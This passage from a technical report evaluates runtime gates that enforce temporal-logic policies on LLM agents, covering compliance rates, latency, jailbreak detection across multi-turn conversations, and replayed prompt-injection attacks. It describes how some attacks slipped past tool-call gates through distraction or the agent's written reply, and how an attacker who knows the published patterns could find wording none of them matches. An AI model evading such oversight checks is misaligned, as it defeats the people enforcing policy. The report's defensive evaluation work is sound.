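| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 57% | 25% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 72% | 40% |

The comparison with AgentSpec is the most useful because the researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules with MENTOR's own translation process. AgentSpec's much lower score in retail therefore suggests that the advice matters as well as the rules. However, AgentSpec recognised events in text by keywords while MENTOR used a language model, which could also account for some of the gap. In company operations, the difference between the two is small relative to the standard errors of about 7 percentage points.

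The gains varied widely between agents. With the prompt shield, GPT-5.4 mini went from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 23% to 26% in retail. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to act on the written advice, and the token shield helped it more in those cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas for the main tests, and compliance dropped when weaker models wrote them.

The delay a gate adds depends mostly on how much it makes the model regenerate and how complex its checks are. On τ-bench's ordinary tasks, Qwen3 32B took 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard, an increase of 44%. Some of the extra time may go to work the policy requires, such as identifying the customer, since runs with AgentSpec also took longer than unguarded runs, at 409 seconds. ContrAgent's check on SOPBench typically took about a tenth of a millisecond per call. Anand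 and colleagues describe MENTOR's delay as negligible, and the most expensive labelling model they used cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

Regenerating only the rejected part of an output takes fewer tokens than prompting the model again. With Qwen3 8B on the retail tasks, Agent-C generated 359 output tokens per use when it could go back within the output and 600 when it had to prompt again. It also completed more tasks when it could go back, 42.1% compared with 36.5%.

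### Do temporal rules catch more than single-step checks?

Temporal rules can certainly catch violations that a check on single calls can't. Xiao and colleagues demonstrate this with four rules:

- a refund needs an earlier policy check;
- after a money-laundering check, nobody may change the file;
- an agent may make at most two transfers;
- after reading untrusted content, an agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything.

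For each rule, the researchers constructed a short trace in which every call would be legitimate in some other run. ContrAgent caught all four violations, and a check with no memory of earlier calls would miss them all. But the researchers designed the traces this way, so the test doesn't show how common such violations are.

The fourth rule also illustrates how a formula can differ from its description. In this report's notation, the published formula is

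¬*send* W *reconfirm*

which doesn't mention untrusted content. It forbids sending anything before the first confirmation, even if the agent has read nothing untrusted. After one confirmation, it permits every later message, whatever the agent reads in between. With *untrusted* true when the agent reads untrusted content, a formula closer to the description is

G(*untrusted* → (¬*send* W *reconfirm*))

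If the agent reads untrusted content and then sends a message without any confirmation, the run violates both formulas, so testing that run wouldn't show how they differ.

Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check recorded runs from 23 models against their SOPBench rules. For every model, at least 74% of the violations caught involved rules about values and thresholds rather than order. Some thresholds apply to running totals, so checking them requires a record of earlier calls, but a limit on the amount in the current call can be checked without one.

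In the recordings, ContrAgent's rules caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential label raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. False alarms occurred in under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent blocked 98% of forbidden tasks in the live test, but the rules caught only 55% of 95 recorded violations. One possible reason is that the live agent had not been given the procedure, so its violations may have been more obvious. The 98% may therefore overstate how well the gate would work with an agent that knows the policy and breaks it in subtler ways.

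Another of ContrAgent's results depends mainly on a rule about single steps, so it is weaker evidence for temporal rules than it appears. On τ²-bench, a different customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required each attempt to follow 37 policy rules, the figure fell to zero in every domain. Nearly every successful run had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, breaking a rule that a gate can check without any history.

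| Domain | Tasks completed in all four attempts | Also following all 37 rules | Without the rule about text and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 0% | 19% |

Rules about order mattered more for some other models. In the telecom domain, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs.

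*SpecGuard* has the cleanest comparison, because the researchers changed the rules while keeping the labels fixed. They wrote ten formulas to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving help that it should refuse. Four formulas describe a forbidden pattern within one turn, meaning a user's message and the reply to it. The other six describe a pattern across two successive turns, such as

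F(*harmful_goal* ∧ X(*continuation* ∧ *assistance*))

The formula describes a forbidden sequence in which the user states a harmful goal, then asks the assistant to continue in the next turn, and the assistant gives substantial help. The rule to enforce is therefore the formula's negation, which is a safety property.

Li and colleagues applied the formulas to 10,075 recorded conversations from three test sets, first with only the four single-turn formulas and then with all ten. The table compares the results by F1, the score used earlier for TRAC.

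| Test set | F1, single-turn formulas | F1, all ten formulas | Additional violations found | Additional false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

Overall, the two-turn formulas found another 381 of the 5,666 conversations labelled as violations, or about 7%, and added only 20 false alarms. Single-turn formulas still accounted for most of the violations detected.

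This comparison may understate the value of history. SpecGuard's temporal formulas go back only one turn, but two of its 15 propositions summarise earlier turns. One of these records whether the user's current request refers to a goal from earlier in the conversation. A formula about a single turn can therefore use history through its labels, much as a running total lets an invariant limit the number of transfers.

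For the shop, these results suggest starting with checks on single steps, then adding temporal rules where the policy depends on the order of steps. A rule that catches few violations may still be essential if each violation is expensive, as an unauthorised refund can be.

### How little the tests cover free text

SpecGuard is the only one of the four systems built mainly to judge conversations. Its F1 scores were well above the best of four other guard models, which scored 0.759, 0.652 and 0.717 on the same three test sets. However, those models judged each turn separately, and an alarm on any turn counted as an alarm for the whole conversation. Their lower scores may be partly due to missing context.

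SpecGuard also raised more false alarms than some of the other guards. It flagged 10.7% of the English SafeDialBench conversations that had no violation, or about 175 of 1,634. The other guards flagged at most 1.8% of these conversations, but they found only 10% to 49% of the violations, while SpecGuard found 97%.

These figures measure detection in finished conversations, not the effect of a live gate. SpecGuard can hold back a reply until the check is complete, and processing averaged 14 milliseconds per turn with four processes sharing the work. But the main tests didn't measure what an attacker would try after being blocked, or how often an ordinary user would get a useful answer.

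The labels come from 52 text patterns and six further patterns that connect related requests. The program can trace every alarm back to the words that caused it, and in a test on random traces, all 1,652 explanations reproduced their alarms. This confirms that the program applies the formulas correctly to the labels, but not that the labels are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them. An attacker who knows the patterns could look for wording that none of them matches, and tests on recorded attacks can't measure how well SpecGuard would resist that.

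SpecGuard found 91% of the attacks in SafeMTData, but this figure doesn't measure how often it recognised a harmful answer. SpecGuard's formulas require substantial help from the assistant, while SafeMTData labels a whole conversation as an attack even if the assistant refuses in its last reply.

In tests, gates that check tool calls but not text have missed some attacks. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo, the tool-call gate ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others achieved their goal in the agent's written reply.

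The reduction is also somewhat optimistic. ContrAgent took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed gate wouldn't have. The replay also counted an attack as stopped once ContrAgent blocked a call, but a live agent could have tried something else. In Ray's live tests on the same benchmark, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present.

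MENTOR uses a language model to label the task description and the text that tools return, but it doesn't check what the agent writes. Anand and colleagues say it is therefore unsuitable for settings that require interaction with people. A shop's chat assistant has to interact with customers, so MENTOR's results provide little evidence about how well a gate would enforce the shop's promise rule.

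### How little they test liveness

MENTOR comes closest to testing liveness. When a user asks for a flight, the gate records a duty to book one, F *booked*. An agent ends its run with a special call, *done*, which MENTOR refuses while any duty is open. What the gate enforces is

¬*done* W *booked*

This is a safety property because a premature *done* completes a bad prefix. It stops the agent from declaring the task finished without a booking, but it doesn't guarantee that a booking ever happens, since the agent may keep making useless calls or run out of time.

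MENTOR also limits how long its gate can reject *done*. On its main benchmark, an agent could make 40 calls, but after 25 the gate would accept *done* even with duties open. This lets a stuck agent finish, but it removes the guarantee that all duties are met first.

A benchmark run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows the manual, so an unfinished duty counts as a failure. A rise in the success rate from 34% to 61% could therefore come from fewer forbidden calls, more completed duties or both.

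In Agent-C's language, *After* can require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. While the run continues, an open file doesn't block anything, because the agent may still close it. If the agent tries to stop before closing it, Agent-C ends the run with an error status. The theorem that every run complies covers only runs that end without this status, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will close the file.

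ContrAgent can require a particular tool call immediately after a trigger. It then rejects any other call, but it can't force the agent to make the required one. For duties without a deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session. The benchmark results don't show how often these reminders work.

CaMeLoT, discussed earlier, tested liveness rules separately, but in only a handful of cases and on plans an agent had not yet carried out. A direct test for the shop would take customers whose first reply had failed the check and count how many then received a valid reply, how many reached a member of staff, and how many were still waiting when the session ended.
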